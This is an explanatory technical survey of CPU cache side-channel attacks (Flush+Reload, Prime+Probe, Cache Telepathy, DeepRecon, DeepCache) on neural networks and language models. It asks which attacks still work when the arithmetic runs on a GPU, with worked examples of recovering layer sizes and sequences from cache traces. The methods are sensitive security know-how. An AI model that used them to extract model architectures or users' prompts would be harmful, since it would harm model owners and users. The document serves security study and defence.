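# CPU cache side channels when a model runs on a GPU

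## What does the CPU still do when a model runs on a GPU, and what can its caches reveal?

A CPU cache side channel lets one program learn what another program on the same computer is doing by timing memory reads. Processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and programs share some of these caches even when the operating system otherwise keeps them apart. Each read by one program can change what the caches hold, and a second program can detect the change with little more than a precise clock. Cryptographers studied the effect early because it exposed secret keys. Researchers had used cache side channels against neural networks by 2018 and against large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by 2025.

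Most large models do their arithmetic on a GPU, a processor built to carry out many calculations at once. A discrete GPU is a separate card, attached to the CPU by a bus, that reads the model from its own memory through its own caches. An attacker who times the CPU's caches can detect only the memory traffic that passes through them, and so can't detect those reads. This protection covers only the arithmetic, though, and running a model involves a good deal of other work.

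### The path of one request

When someone types a question to a chatbot running on a desktop computer with a discrete GPU, the software first has to turn the text into numbers, because a neural network works on numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has one of about 128,000. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, cuts the text into short stretches and breaks each stretch into its smallest symbols. It then repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that ranks highest in a fixed list of merge rules, until no rule applies.

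The model converts each token number into a vector by reading one row of the token embedding table, then passes the vectors through its layers. The first pass processes the whole question and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, feeds it back as input, and repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

The GPU does most of the computation in each pass, but host code, the part of the program that runs on the CPU, has to queue each kernel, or GPU function. Programmers call this a kernel launch. After every pass, a token number comes back to the CPU, where the detokenizer looks up the matching piece of text in a decode table. Chat programs usually look up each token as soon as it arrives, which is why answers appear a word or so at a time.

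In ordinary software the work divides as follows.

| Step | On the CPU? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into tokens | Always | Standard tokenizers are CPU programs |
| Reading the token embedding table | Sometimes | The placement of the table |
| Queuing GPU kernels | Always | The GPU waits for host code |
| Arithmetic of layers placed on the GPU | Never | The GPU reads these weights itself |
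| Arithmetic of layers left off the GPU | Always | Usually too little GPU memory, or a user's setting |
| Picking the next token | Sometimes | The design of the program |
| Turning token numbers into text | Always | The decode table sits in CPU memory |

Users can often choose where a model's layers are placed. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers, lists a setting for the number of layers to store in GPU memory. Another setting keeps the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, on the CPU. A model described as running on a GPU may therefore be only partly stored there.

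Kernel launches are the least obvious of the CPU's duties because engineers have worked to reduce them. Launching every GPU kernel separately takes time, so Nvidia's CUDA Graphs let host code record a whole sequence of launches once and replay it with a single call. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CPU is still needed at least once for every generated token. For example, host code has to check whether the answer has ended and then launch the next graph. *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same account of every mainstream program for serving language models. After each step, control returns to host code, which decides which requests to process together next and tracks the GPU memory that holds each conversation's intermediate results.

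The *Blink* paper also profiles a single transformer layer, the repeating unit of a language model. Separate calls on the CPU dispatched the attention calculation, stored intermediate results, launched GPU kernels and allocated memory. When another program kept the machine busy, these calls took between 81 and 172 per cent longer, while a matrix multiplication on the GPU still took about 0.41 milliseconds.

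"Always" in the table describes the software that people ordinarily run, but two research prototypes work differently. In Blink, the host CPU loads the model, records the graphs and then takes no further part. A GPU kernel that runs continuously handles the scheduling, and a SmartNIC, a network card with its own processor cores, converts between text and tokens. A program on the host CPU does not share those cores' private caches. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues, 2026) describes GraphTok, which moves only the tokenizer to the GPU, to save time. When the GPU can reuse its earlier work on a prompt of 130,000 tokens, splitting the text takes up 67 per cent of the wait for the first token, against 2 per cent when the GPU starts afresh. GraphTok still sends short inputs, such as a one-line question, to a CPU tokenizer, and it can return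 the token numbers to the CPU for existing serving programs that need them there.

### Cache levels and the time of a read

Reading from main memory takes a processor hundreds of clock cycles. Caches avoid most of that wait by holding copies of memory in fixed-size blocks called cache lines, usually of 64 bytes. A line's address determines its cache set, the small group of slots where it can be stored. When those slots are full, a new line displaces an old one.

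*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes modern CPUs as typically having two levels of cache private to each core and a last level shared by all cores. For example, on the four-core Intel chip used for the measurements in *FLUSH+RELOAD* (Yarom and Falkner, 2014), each core has a first-level (L1) cache with 32 kilobytes for data and 32 for instructions, and a second-level (L2) cache of 256 kilobytes. All four cores share a third-level cache of 6 megabytes.

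Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets one core run two hardware threads at once, and both share that core's "private" L1 cache. An attacker on the victim's core can therefore observe the L1 cache, while an attacker on a different core has to use the last-level cache.

Cache side channels depend on the difference in read time between a hit, when the cache already holds the line, and a miss, when the processor must fetch it from memory. Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, timed reads from a language model's file and found about 100 cycles for a hit and 370 for a miss. Yarom and Falkner measured 44 cycles for reads from the L1 cache and mostly 270 to 290 for reads from memory. They set the threshold between hit and miss at 120 cycles because data that a victim on another core has just used arrives from the slower L3 cache. These times vary between machines, but a program can measure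 them itself, and hit and miss times hardly overlap.

Programs that share a CPU cache can also interfere with each other unintentionally. The *Blink* paper describes an experiment in which a file-compression program ran beside vLLM, a popular serving program, with the model on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The share of last-level cache lookups that missed rose from 7 per cent to 43 per cent, and to 72 per cent under heavier load. The experiment involved no attack and leaked no secret, but it shows that a GPU-served model and an unrelated program compete for the same CPU cache. One of the two attacks below exploits this kind of competition.

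### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

When two programs use the same software library, the operating system saves memory by keeping one physical copy of the library's code and letting both programs map it. One program, the attacker, picks the cache line that holds the start of some function and removes it from every cache level with an ordinary instruction on Intel-type processors. The attacker waits briefly, then reads the line again and times the read. If the read takes 100 cycles, the line was loaded again during the wait, so the other program, the victim, probably ran the function, whereas a read of 370 cycles means the line was still missing. Repeating this many thousands of times a second gives a timeline of when the function ran. Yarom and Falkner named the method Flush+Reload and tested it between two programs under one operating system and between separate virtual machines.

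The method has known sources of error. If the victim's access overlaps with the attacker's reload, the attacker misses the access. A longer wait makes this rarer but shows less precisely when each access happened. Processors also fetch lines that they predict a program will soon need, and the attacker can mistake such a fetch for a real access.

Flush+Reload requires shared pages, which are pages of physical memory that both programs have mapped. The system prevents either program from altering the other's view of these pages, but this doesn't hide differences in access time. Shared pages usually come from shared libraries. Two programs that map the same file also ordinarily share its physical pages, and llama.cpp memory-maps the model file by default, according to a January 2026 copy of its Debian manual page. Some systems also find and merge identical pages in memory, which is called deduplication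 and can create sharing even between virtual machines.

Prime+Probe doesn't require the attacker and victim to share memory pages. For example, in an L1 data cache with 64 sets of eight slots each, the attacker first reads enough of its own data to fill all 512 slots. The victim then reads a single value whose address belongs to set 17, which pushes out one of the attacker's cache lines. When the attacker reads its data again, every read is fast except one in set 17, so the attacker learns that the victim used some address belonging to that set.

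Prime+Probe shows the attacker that the victim used some address in a cache set, but not which one. Weiss and colleagues estimate that on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, more than 100 million addresses fall into each L1 set. A real victim also touches many sets in a short time, and the difference between a hit and a miss in L1 can be only a few cycles, since a displaced line is often still in the next level of cache. Prime+Probe is therefore much noisier than Flush+Reload. It requires only that the attacker and victim compete for the same sets. For the L1 cache, this means running on the victim's own core, in practice on the other SMT thread. The last-level cache can be probed from any core that shares it, but the attacker then faces thousands of sets, which take longer to fill, and the operating system's memory management hides which addresses belong to which set.

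### Code leakage and data leakage

A cache holds both a program's instructions and its data, and an attacker learns different things from a trace of each.

Code leakage reveals which function ran. The textbook case is a routine in older versions of the encryption program GnuPG that raises a number to a secret power. For each binary digit of the secret exponent, the routine squares, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies. The exponent 1011 produces the sequence square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply. Anyone who can tell when the two functions run can work out the digits from that sequence without seeing any number from the calculation.

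With data leakage, the same instructions run every time, but the address they read depends on the secret. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AES, an encryption standard whose designers proposed lookup tables for speed. Which table entry the program reads depends partly on the key, so the pattern of reads gives information about the key. At best, the attacker can identify the cache line that the program read. If the entries are four bytes each, sixteen fit in a line, so the attacker learns only which group of sixteen the program used.

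Both patterns have counterparts in a neural network. The framework that runs the network has a function for each type of layer, and these functions run in the order of the layers. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, chose such functions in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. The paper argues that it makes no difference whether a CPU or a GPU does the calculating, because the functions sit above the code written for particular hardware. The order of functions reveals little about the words of a conversation, since an ordinary language model runs the same layers for "Lima" as for "Quito". But the two words have different table rows, at different addresses.

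Flush+Reload requires memory that the attacker shares with the victim. Operating systems share library code by default, as Weiss and colleagues note, but they share data only under special conditions, such as a jointly mapped file or deduplication. An attacker can therefore generally use Flush+Reload on code, but on data only in some set-ups. Where the data is not shared, the attacker has to use Prime+Probe instead.

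### Three secrets and one attacker

A running model may contain three things worth hiding. One is its architecture: the number and types of its layers, how they connect, and the simple functions applied between them. A good architecture takes effort to find, and knowing it helps with further attacks. Hong and colleagues give the example of an antivirus product built on a neural network. An attacker persuades the victim to install a browser add-on that monitors the caches and works out the architecture. The attacker then trains a substitute on public data and uses it to prepare malware that the real product will classify as harmless, without having to submit suspicious files to that product in the process.

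The weights, the numbers the model learned in training, are a second secret. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. Cache attacks are poorly suited to stealing weights because timing reveals the address of a read, not the value stored there. A program that reads all its weights in a fixed order leaves the same trace whatever their values are. The weights can leak only where their values change what the program does, for instance if it skips multiplications by zero.

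The user's prompts and the model's answers also need protection. Gao and colleagues observe that people choose local models for confidential work, such as private email or financial analysis, to avoid sending it to an outside company. Many of these users run a model that anyone can download, so its architecture and weights are already public, leaving only the text to protect. An attacker can also use the public file to work out where each row of the embedding table lies.

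The attacker in all these papers is co-located with the victim, meaning it is a program or another tenant on the same physical CPU. It might be a desktop application, an editor plug-in or a colleague's account on a shared server. It can run its own code and time its own reads, but it has no administrator rights, cannot read the victim's memory directly and does not tamper with the victim's software. Adiletta and Sunar also assume the attacker has no access to the victim's GPU and no physical measuring equipment.

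The papers otherwise assume different attackers. Hong and colleagues assume an attacker who shares a framework library with the victim and only watches. The attacker in *I Know What You Said* is also passive, but needs shared access to the model file, normally by opening it, and a victim whose embedding lookup runs on the CPU. The attacker in Weiss and colleagues' paper needs no shared data, but must run on the victim's core through SMT and can send its own prompts to the victim's model beforehand to learn what each token looks like in the cache.

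None of these attackers needs access to the GPU. For each of the three secrets, the assumption about GPUs is safe only if the functions the CPU still runs and the addresses it reads do not depend on that secret in a way these attackers can detect.

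## Which known cache attacks fail once the arithmetic moves to the GPU?

A GPU most clearly protects one part of a model's architecture, the layer sizes, because the most detailed cache attack on them relies on the CPU doing the matrix multiplication. That attack, *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020), targeted CPUs because companies such as Facebook and Amazon then used them widely for inference, which means running a trained model on new inputs.

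### How a CPU library multiplies matrices

Multiplying two large matrices uses each number many times. If a program works through whole rows and columns, a number often drops out of the cache before the program needs it again. Libraries such as OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL avoid this by cutting the matrices into tiles that fit in the cache and finishing most of the work on one tile before loading the next.

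The tile size is chosen to suit the processor and is the same for every model. OpenBLAS's tile size is in its public source code, and Yan and colleagues worked out MKL's by enlarging a matrix until the library made one more pass. A matrix with more rows needs more tiles, so the number of passes depends on the matrix's dimensions. An attacker who knows the tile size can estimate those dimensions by counting the passes.

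OpenBLAS calls one function to copy a tile of the left matrix into a buffer, another to copy a slice of the right matrix, and a third to multiply the two. An attacker who shares the library with the victim can use Flush+Reload on one cache line in each copying function. Yan and colleagues chose lines inside the functions' inner loops, which the processor runs many times per call, so each call produces a cluster of hits that stands out from noise.

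### Working back to one layer

A convolutional layer, the kind that image-recognition networks rely on, slides small filters over a picture and computes one number for each filter at each position. Suppose the picture has 8 by 8 positions with four values, or channels, at each, and the layer has six filters that each cover 3 by 3 positions. Each filter then contains 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 numbers. A border of zeros around the picture lets the filters be applied at all 64 positions.

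Software commonly turns this layer into one matrix multiplication. The left matrix has 64 rows, one for each position, and each row lists the 36 values that a filter covers there. The right matrix has 36 rows and six columns, one for each filter.

Suppose the library uses tiles 20 rows high and 10 columns wide, and copies filters two at a time. It starts with a strip made up of the left matrix's first ten columns. It copies one left tile (L), then three pairs of filters (R, R, R), then the remaining three left tiles (L, L, L), and multiplies after every copy except the first. The library does the same for each further strip, so the attacker sees the pattern LRRRLLL four times.

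Each pattern contains four Ls, so the left matrix has 61 to 80 rows. The four repeats mean it has 31 to 40 columns. The three Rs mean there are five or six filters.

The attacker can narrow these ranges by timing the passes. OpenBLAS divides what is left equally between the last two passes to avoid a small final one, so it handles the 64 rows as 20, 20, 12 and 12. The last pass takes about 60 per cent as long as a full one, so the attacker calculates 2 × 20 + 2 × 0.6 × 20 = 64 rows. The strips are 10, 10, 8 and 8 columns wide, and the same method gives 36 columns.

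The attacker has already measured the previous layer and knows it produces four channels. Dividing 36 by 4 gives 9, whose square root is 3, so the filters are 3 by 3. An attacker can work forward like this from the first layer because the network's number of input channels is public.

The number of multiplications in the same trace gives the number of layers, after allowing for several pictures being processed together. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, the size of the weight matrix gives the number of neurons. If the number of positions falls from one layer to the next, the network has either pooled neighbouring values or moved its filters in larger steps, though the trace doesn't show which. An unusually long gap between two multiplications suggests a shortcut, where the network adds in the output of an earlier layer.

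This method needs at least one full-sized pass for comparison, so it gives only a range when a dimension spans two tiles or fewer. That happens often because real tiles are large. On the machine Yan and colleagues used, OpenBLAS's tiles were 512 rows by 256 columns. One layer had 784 positions, but the trace narrowed the number only to between 524 and 1,536. The researchers found 784 by discarding values that didn't fit the neighbouring layers, such as those that implied a fractional filter width or pooling size.

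### What the attack recovered

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, running on a four-core Intel workstation. The attacker and the victim ran on different cores and shared only the last-level cache. The table shows how many architectures remained possible after each version of the attack.

| Network | Before the attack | OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | MKL, Flush+Reload | MKL, Prime+Probe |
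|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Over 5.4 × 10¹² | 16 | 16 | 64 | 1,936 |
| ResNet-50 | Over 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 512 | 512 | 6,144 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The figures in the "before" column depend heavily on what is counted. For VGG-16, the published paper counts only the network's five distinct layers, with 352 possible settings each, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², architectures. The preprint, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), started from more than 10³⁵ architectures for VGG. Both ended with 16 candidates, so the number remaining is a better measure of the attack than the size of the reduction.

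To find the right candidate, the attacker trains a network for each one and compares its answers with the victim's. Yan and colleagues assumed that each network would take two days of GPU time at about $3 an hour. At that rate, training would cost around $2,000 for 16 candidates, about $74,000 for 512 and more than $884,000 for 6,144.

MKL was harder to attack because it handles small matrices differently. It skips the copying step and runs a single loop instead of three nested ones, and Prime+Probe could not extract useful information from that loop. This problem accounts for most of the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ remaining candidates for ResNet-50. Excluding the last of the network's four module types reduces the number to 41,472.

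### The same layer on a discrete GPU

When a discrete GPU runs the layer, host code launches a GPU kernel and the GPU does the multiplication. The GPU also works in tiles. *InferNet* (2023) describes how it divides the input matrix into blocks and assigns them to GPU threads that work in parallel. But this happens inside the GPU kernel, so the CPU doesn't call a function for each tile. The victim never runs OpenBLAS's copying functions for this layer, and an attacker who monitors them records only slow reloads, unless other work on the machine uses the same library.

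In 2018, Hong and colleagues compared the *Cache Telepathy* preprint with DeepRecon, their own attack on TensorFlow's layer functions. They pointed out that the multiplication library's functions can enter a cache shared by attacker and victim only if the multiplication happens on the CPU. They could also extend DeepRecon to monitor Eigen, the library TensorFlow uses to multiply matrices on a CPU. The extension revealed the number of parameters in convolutional and fully connected layers, which the layer functions alone do not reveal. They acknowledged that the extension works only on a CPU.

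This conclusion is inferred from how the software works, and Yan and colleagues measured only CPU victims. It almost certainly holds for these attacks, though, because a function that doesn't run can't load its own code into a cache. It covers only the layers that run on the GPU, so an attacker may still be able to measure any that stay on the CPU.

Host code has to tell the GPU how large the matrices are, but it passes the dimensions as numbers, and cache timing doesn't reveal stored values. The choice of GPU kernel may still give a weaker clue. *InferNet* notes that Nvidia's cuDNN library may use a different method for 3 by 3 filters than for 5 by 5 ones. If host code runs different instructions to make that choice, an attacker might learn something about the filter size, though much less than from a count of tiles.

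### An attack on reads instead of functions

*Cache Telepathy* relies on knowing which library functions to watch. Some networks don't use such a library, because compilers such as TVM and Glow translate the trained network into a standalone program with multiplication code generated for that network. The attacker and victim then share no library code, so the attacker can't use Flush+Reload or study the victim's functions in advance.

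*DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to recover the architecture. The compiler divides up each layer according to the layer's type and dimensions, and this division determines the order in which the program reads its data. An attacker using Prime+Probe therefore sees a repeating pattern of cache activity for each layer. The attacker identifies the layer by comparing the pattern's shape and number of repeats with a database of known layers, using a neural network trained to ignore noise.

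The researchers built the database from 30 image-recognition models and kept the two victims, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, out of the training data. By probing the last-level cache, they identified every layer type and dimension in three of the four combinations of network and compiler. In the fourth, ResNet-18 compiled with TVM, they identified 95.2 per cent of the layer types and 92.6 per cent of the layer settings, such as filter size and number of channels.

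Probing the L1 cache worked less well, even though that cache is usually easier to attack. With ResNet-18 compiled by Glow, for example, the attack recovered only 71.9 per cent of the settings. Some of Glow's code used the L1 cache so inefficiently that it filled it twice in one loop iteration. Since a round of probing can take thousands of clock cycles, the attacker learned only that the victim had used nearly every cache set.

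DeepCache shows that an attacker can recover layer dimensions from a CPU without a shared library. The attack uses the pattern and the number of repeats in a layer's reads of inputs and weights. It would lose both on a discrete GPU, where those reads go through caches that, as Gao and colleagues note, the hardware does not keep in sync with the CPU's. Liu and colleagues worked on CPUs partly because GPU makers already supply well-tuned libraries, so deep-learning compilers are used mostly for cheaper, lower-power hardware. They suggest the method could be adapted to other devices with vulnerable caches, but for a discrete GPU the attacker would have to observe the GPU's own caches.

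*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) describes an attacker who runs code on one GPU, observes the L2 cache of a second, and recovers the number of neurons in a hidden layer. Moving the arithmetic to a GPU therefore moves the evidence of layer sizes from the CPU's caches to the GPU's. This separation doesn't hold for every GPU. On Apple's chips, the CPU and GPU share a system-level cache, and *SLAC* (2026) reports that a program on the CPU can detect the GPU's reads there.

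### What the CPU attacker loses

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of such attacks (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), says that *Cache Telepathy* (Yan et al.) and *DeepCache* (Liu et al.) recover a network's parameters as well as its architecture. If "parameters" means the weights, this overstates both attacks. *Cache Telepathy* was designed to narrow down the architecture, and *DeepCache* states that it does not aim to steal weights, though it does recover how the program arranges them in memory. Since neither attack recovers weight values even when the model runs on a CPU, a discrete GPU can't be credited with preventing them from doing so.

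Moving the arithmetic to the GPU removes the CPU's trace of it, which consists of the calls for each tile and the reads of inputs and weights. The attacker therefore can't directly measure the number of neurons in a layer, the number and width of its filters, or the size of its output. The order of the layers may still be visible, because host code has to start each layer's work. An attacker who can read that order and recognises a published network such as ResNet-50 can look up its dimensions.

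## Does the host code still reveal the sequence of layers?

The host code probably still reveals the sequence of layers when a framework runs the network one layer at a time. Before the GPU can compute a layer, host code must call the functions that prepare it, and an attacker who shares the framework's library with the victim can detect those calls with Flush+Reload. However, the two papers that make this argument report measurements only from CPUs, and newer software often starts many layers with a single call.

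### One function for each type of layer

Programmers describe a network through the top level of a framework such as TensorFlow. The bottom level holds hardware-specific code, including the matrix libraries that Yan and colleagues attacked. In the middle level, each type of layer has its own code, which checks input sizes, reserves memory for the result and passes the work to the bottom level. DeepRecon, the attack that Hong and colleagues published in 2018, targets functions in this middle level.

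The attacker first reads the framework's public source code and picks a function for each feature of interest. Hong and colleagues picked eight functions in TensorFlow 1.9, one each for convolutional layers, fully connected layers, max pooling, average pooling, ReLU, softmax, merges and bias addition. Max pooling and average pooling shrink a layer's output by keeping the largest or the mean of neighbouring values. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. A merge adds the outputs of two branches, and bias addition adds constants learned in training.

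A ninth function runs once per query, so the attacker can tell where the trace of one picture ends and the next begins. A tenth runs only during training, once for each layer that the training updates. Developers often adapt a published network by retraining only its last few layers, and the attacker can use the calls to this function to work out how many layers they left unchanged.

The researchers ran the attacker and the victim as ordinary programs on one computer with an Intel i7-4600M processor. The victim classified pictures with 13 published image-recognition networks. For each network, they recorded ten single queries and averaged the counts. The results for two of the networks follow.

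| Function | VGG19, actual | VGG19, observed | ResNet50, actual | ResNet50, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 16 | 16.2 | 53 | 54.7 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 18 | 18 | 49 | 48.9 |
| Max pooling | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average pooling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Merge | 0 | 0.6 | 16 | 15.9 |
| Biases | 19 | 18.7 | 50 | 49.8 |

Adding up the differences gives 1.1 errors among 62 attributes for VGG19 and 2.3 errors among 172 attributes for ResNet50, although the paper gives the ResNet50 total as 173. Single queries may be less accurate than this suggests, because averaging lets an extra event in one query cancel a missing event in another. The paper's text gives higher figures, 2.6 and 3.1 errors, without explaining the difference.

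Some of the other networks gave much worse results. The attacker counted about 99 merges in ResNet101, which has 32 by the paper's count, and about 152 in ResNet152, which has 50. By the same calculation, ResNet101 had 73 errors among 235 attributes. The number of extra merges was the same in single queries and in longer recordings, so they probably came from other operations that use the same function, not from random noise.

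An attacker can still recognise a network measured beforehand when a surplus appears every time. Hong and colleagues trained decision trees, simple classifiers that apply a series of checks to the counts, on 50 observations of each network. The best tree identified the right network every time, and the average accuracy over repeated tests was about 90 per cent.

### Rebuilding ResNet50 from its trace

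The order of the calls gives more information than the totals. A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which ends by adding the block's input to its result. An "identity" block contains three convolutions, and a "residual" block contains a fourth, which resizes the input so that it can be added to the result.

In a trace of ResNet50, the attacker first sees a convolution, a ReLU and a max pooling. After that, every merge marks the end of a block, so the attacker counts the convolutions since the previous merge. The counts come out as follows:

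4, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3

Each 4 is a residual block and each 3 is an identity block. The sixteen blocks contain 52 convolutions. With the one at the start, the network has 53 convolutions, followed by a single fully connected layer. An attacker who knows the ResNet family can recognise this as ResNet50. The 50 in the name is the fully connected layer plus 49 convolutions, excluding the four resizing convolutions.

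The paper's printed trace contains mistakes, but they don't prevent this. In the residual blocks, for example, the attacker recorded ReLUs after the second and third convolutions instead of after the first and second. The attacker would see that order if TensorFlow ran the resizing convolution first, so these may not be measurement errors. Either way, the block still has four convolutions.

For VGG16, the attacker splits the trace at the five pooling layers and finds groups of two, two, three, three and three convolutions, followed by three fully connected layers. This sequence matches two published versions of VGG16, and the attacker can't tell from the trace which one is running.

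These reconstructions depend on knowing how VGG and ResNet networks are built. The trace gives the order in which functions ran, but not each layer's size or which earlier output it used. With an unfamiliar design, the attacker can't look up these details and has only a list of layer types.

### The claim that the hardware makes no difference

Hong and colleagues call DeepRecon "agnostic to the type of processing hardware", from one CPU to a cluster of GPUs, because TensorFlow should call these middle-level functions wherever the arithmetic takes place. The only processor they name is the Intel CPU, and neither the main text nor the appendices describe a test on a GPU.

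The reasoning is broadly sound, but TensorFlow's public source code complicates the details. DeepRecon detects convolutions by watching a function in conv_ops.cc. In a later version of that file, the function that checks a convolution's sizes and reserves memory is a template. The compiler generates a separate function from the template for each type of device, so the CPU and GPU versions occupy different cache lines although they share the same source code.

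Below that function, the same file has separate launchers for CPUs and GPUs. DeepRecon's table lists the monitored convolution function under the same name as these launchers, so DeepRecon may have monitored code that runs only when the model is on a CPU. The other layer types may have the same problem. For instance, TensorFlow registers a CPU version of the function that adds biases.

An attacker who watched only the CPU version of each layer's code would see nothing when the layers ran on a GPU. But the source code is public, so the attacker could easily watch the GPU versions instead. Watching both would also show whether each layer ran on the CPU or the GPU. The method may therefore work for GPUs, but the attacker would probably need a different list of cache lines.

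A GPU's speed also makes the calls harder to count. In the paper's timing tests, ResNet50 took an average of 17.88 seconds per inference, which is slow even for a CPU and may include loading the network. At that pace, the watched functions run about ten times a second. A GPU runs such a network in a small fraction of a second, so the calls come much closer together. If the victim calls the same function twice between two of the attacker's reloads, the attacker counts only one call.

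The attacker can partly make up for this by watching many queries, since the network runs the same layers each time. In the CPU tests, averaging over ten consecutive queries didn't reduce the errors, and for VGG19 they rose from 1.1 to 2.3. The attacker would probably have to line up the traces call by call and look for events missing from some of them. A language model provides many repetitions to compare because it runs its layers again for every token. But those layers are mostly copies of one block, so the attacker would learn little more than the number of copies.

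### Adding the duration of each call

Recognising published networks doesn't help an attacker when the design is new. Companies often find new designs through neural architecture search, in which a program tries many architectures and keeps the best. One well-known search used almost 40,000 hours of GPU time. A 2020 attack by the DeepRecon group targets such designs, using the duration of calls as well as their order.

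Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), in *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time*, ran the victim in a virtual machine on an Intel E3-1245 v6 processor and monitored functions in PyTorch 1.2 and TensorFlow 1.14 through the last-level cache. In a small test network, the first convolution took 2 million clock cycles and the second took 3.668 million. The attacker can time convolutions of many sizes on a similar machine in advance, then compare the victim's times with these to rule out most sizes.

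The attacker also has to work out how the layers connect. One of the two victims was MalConv, a malware detector that feeds the bytes of a program through two branches and multiplies the results. The multiplication in the trace shows where the branches meet but not where they separate, so the attacker's program listed all 20 arrangements that fit the trace.

For each arrangement, the program then tried layer sizes that matched the measured times. It discarded any arrangement that couldn't turn MalConv's input, 8 rows of 2 million numbers, into a single output. Only one arrangement passed, and it was correct in every detail.

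The other victim, ProxylessNAS-CPU, was too deep to analyze one layer at a time. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew which layer types the architecture search could choose from and that the search built networks from repeated blocks. The attacker looked for recurring sequences in the trace and found nine possible blocks, which could be combined into 180,224 networks.

To narrow these down, the attacker also counted calls to the matrix library. One layer, which applied a separate filter to each channel, made 143 calls. Since networks usually have an even number of channels, the layer probably had 142 or 144, and it in fact had 144. The attack took 12 hours of CPU time and left a single candidate, which was again correct.

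An appendix to the paper argues that the attack is "not fundamentally different for GPUs". The framework calls the same C++ function for CPUs and GPUs, and that function decides which processor to use. Larger layers also take longer on a GPU. The attacker would therefore only need to prepare a new list of times. Like DeepRecon, the paper gives no GPU measurements.

The paper's list of watched functions weakens this argument. The PyTorch function for one type of ReLU is in a file with "CPU" in its name. Other functions belong to OpenBLAS, Eigen and MKL-DNN, the libraries that multiply matrices on the CPU. On a discrete GPU, the attacker would no longer see the 143 calls, just as the attack by Yan and colleagues would lose its count of tiles. Durations would then be the only clue to layer sizes.

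### Why the host's timing no longer matches the layer's size

Durations are a poor clue on a GPU because kernel launches are normally asynchronous. The host code adds a kernel to a queue and starts preparing the next one without waiting for the GPU to finish. The time it takes on each layer is therefore only the time needed to prepare and queue it, which is much the same for large and small layers.

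Suppose a network has three layers that take the GPU 2, 0.1 and 1 milliseconds to run. The host code queues each layer in 0.01 milliseconds, so it has queued all three after 0.03 milliseconds, when the GPU has barely begun the first. It then waits about 3.1 milliseconds for the result. An attacker watching the CPU's cache sees three evenly spaced calls followed by a long wait.

The attacker can still measure the total running time, which gives an upper bound on the network's size, but can't tell which layer took most of that time. The appendix to *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time* is right that larger layers take a GPU longer, but that doesn't help an attacker who can only time the host code.

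However, host code sometimes has to wait for the GPU partway through a network, for example when it needs a calculated value to decide what to run next. Developers can also make every launch wait for the GPU, which helps them find faults. If the queue fills up, host code has to wait for a space, and it then runs at the GPU's pace.

The first run of a network may be another exception. TensorFlow's convolution code has an autotuning setting that tries several methods for a layer, times them and keeps the fastest. If the host code waits for each trial to finish, the host code's timing depends on the layer's size. An attacker already watching during the first run might then get the durations that later runs don't reveal.

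Neither paper by Hong and colleagues discusses asynchronous launches, so this analysis is inferred from how kernel launches work. It suggests that the two attacks would perform very differently on a GPU. DeepRecon uses only the order of the calls, which asynchronous launches preserve. The 2020 attack could still list the possible arrangements of layers, but it would lose most of the evidence it used to choose between them.

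### Fused layers

The order of the calls also reveals less when software combines layers. A convolution, the addition of its biases and a ReLU need three GPU kernels when run separately. Operator fusion combines them into one kernel, which saves time by keeping intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to GPU memory and reading them back. Host code then makes one call instead of three, and the separate functions for biases and ReLU don't run.

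Fusing biases and ReLUs into the convolutions would remove two of DeepRecon's four most useful counts. Hong and colleagues ranked the eight counts by how well each distinguished the 13 networks. ReLUs came first, merges second, convolutions third and biases fourth. The attacker could watch for the fused function instead, but would have to know which combinations the victim's software uses.

Earlier attacks used machine learning to infer a network's architecture from various side channels. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these attacks fail when a compiler such as TVM has fused the network's layers. The paper proposes a new attack for fused networks, so fusion may only delay attackers.

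Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the existing attacks on frameworks would work on a network compiled whole into a standalone program. Their own attack, DeepCache, relies on memory reads that no longer go through the CPU's caches when a discrete GPU runs the network.

Compilation is no longer only for specialists. Liu and colleagues point out that PyTorch began using it with version 2.0. But even a compiled program has to queue its GPU kernels, usually through a driver library from the GPU's manufacturer. An attacker who shares that library could count kernel launches by watching its launch function. Because the same function starts every kernel, this would reveal the number and timing of the launches but not which layers the kernels belong to.

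### Recorded graphs

CUDA Graphs can hide even the number of launches, because host code replays a recorded sequence of them with a single call. The framework's functions for each layer don't run during a replay. If one graph covered all of ResNet50, a single launch would replace the 172 events that DeepRecon looks for, and that launch would look the same for any other network.

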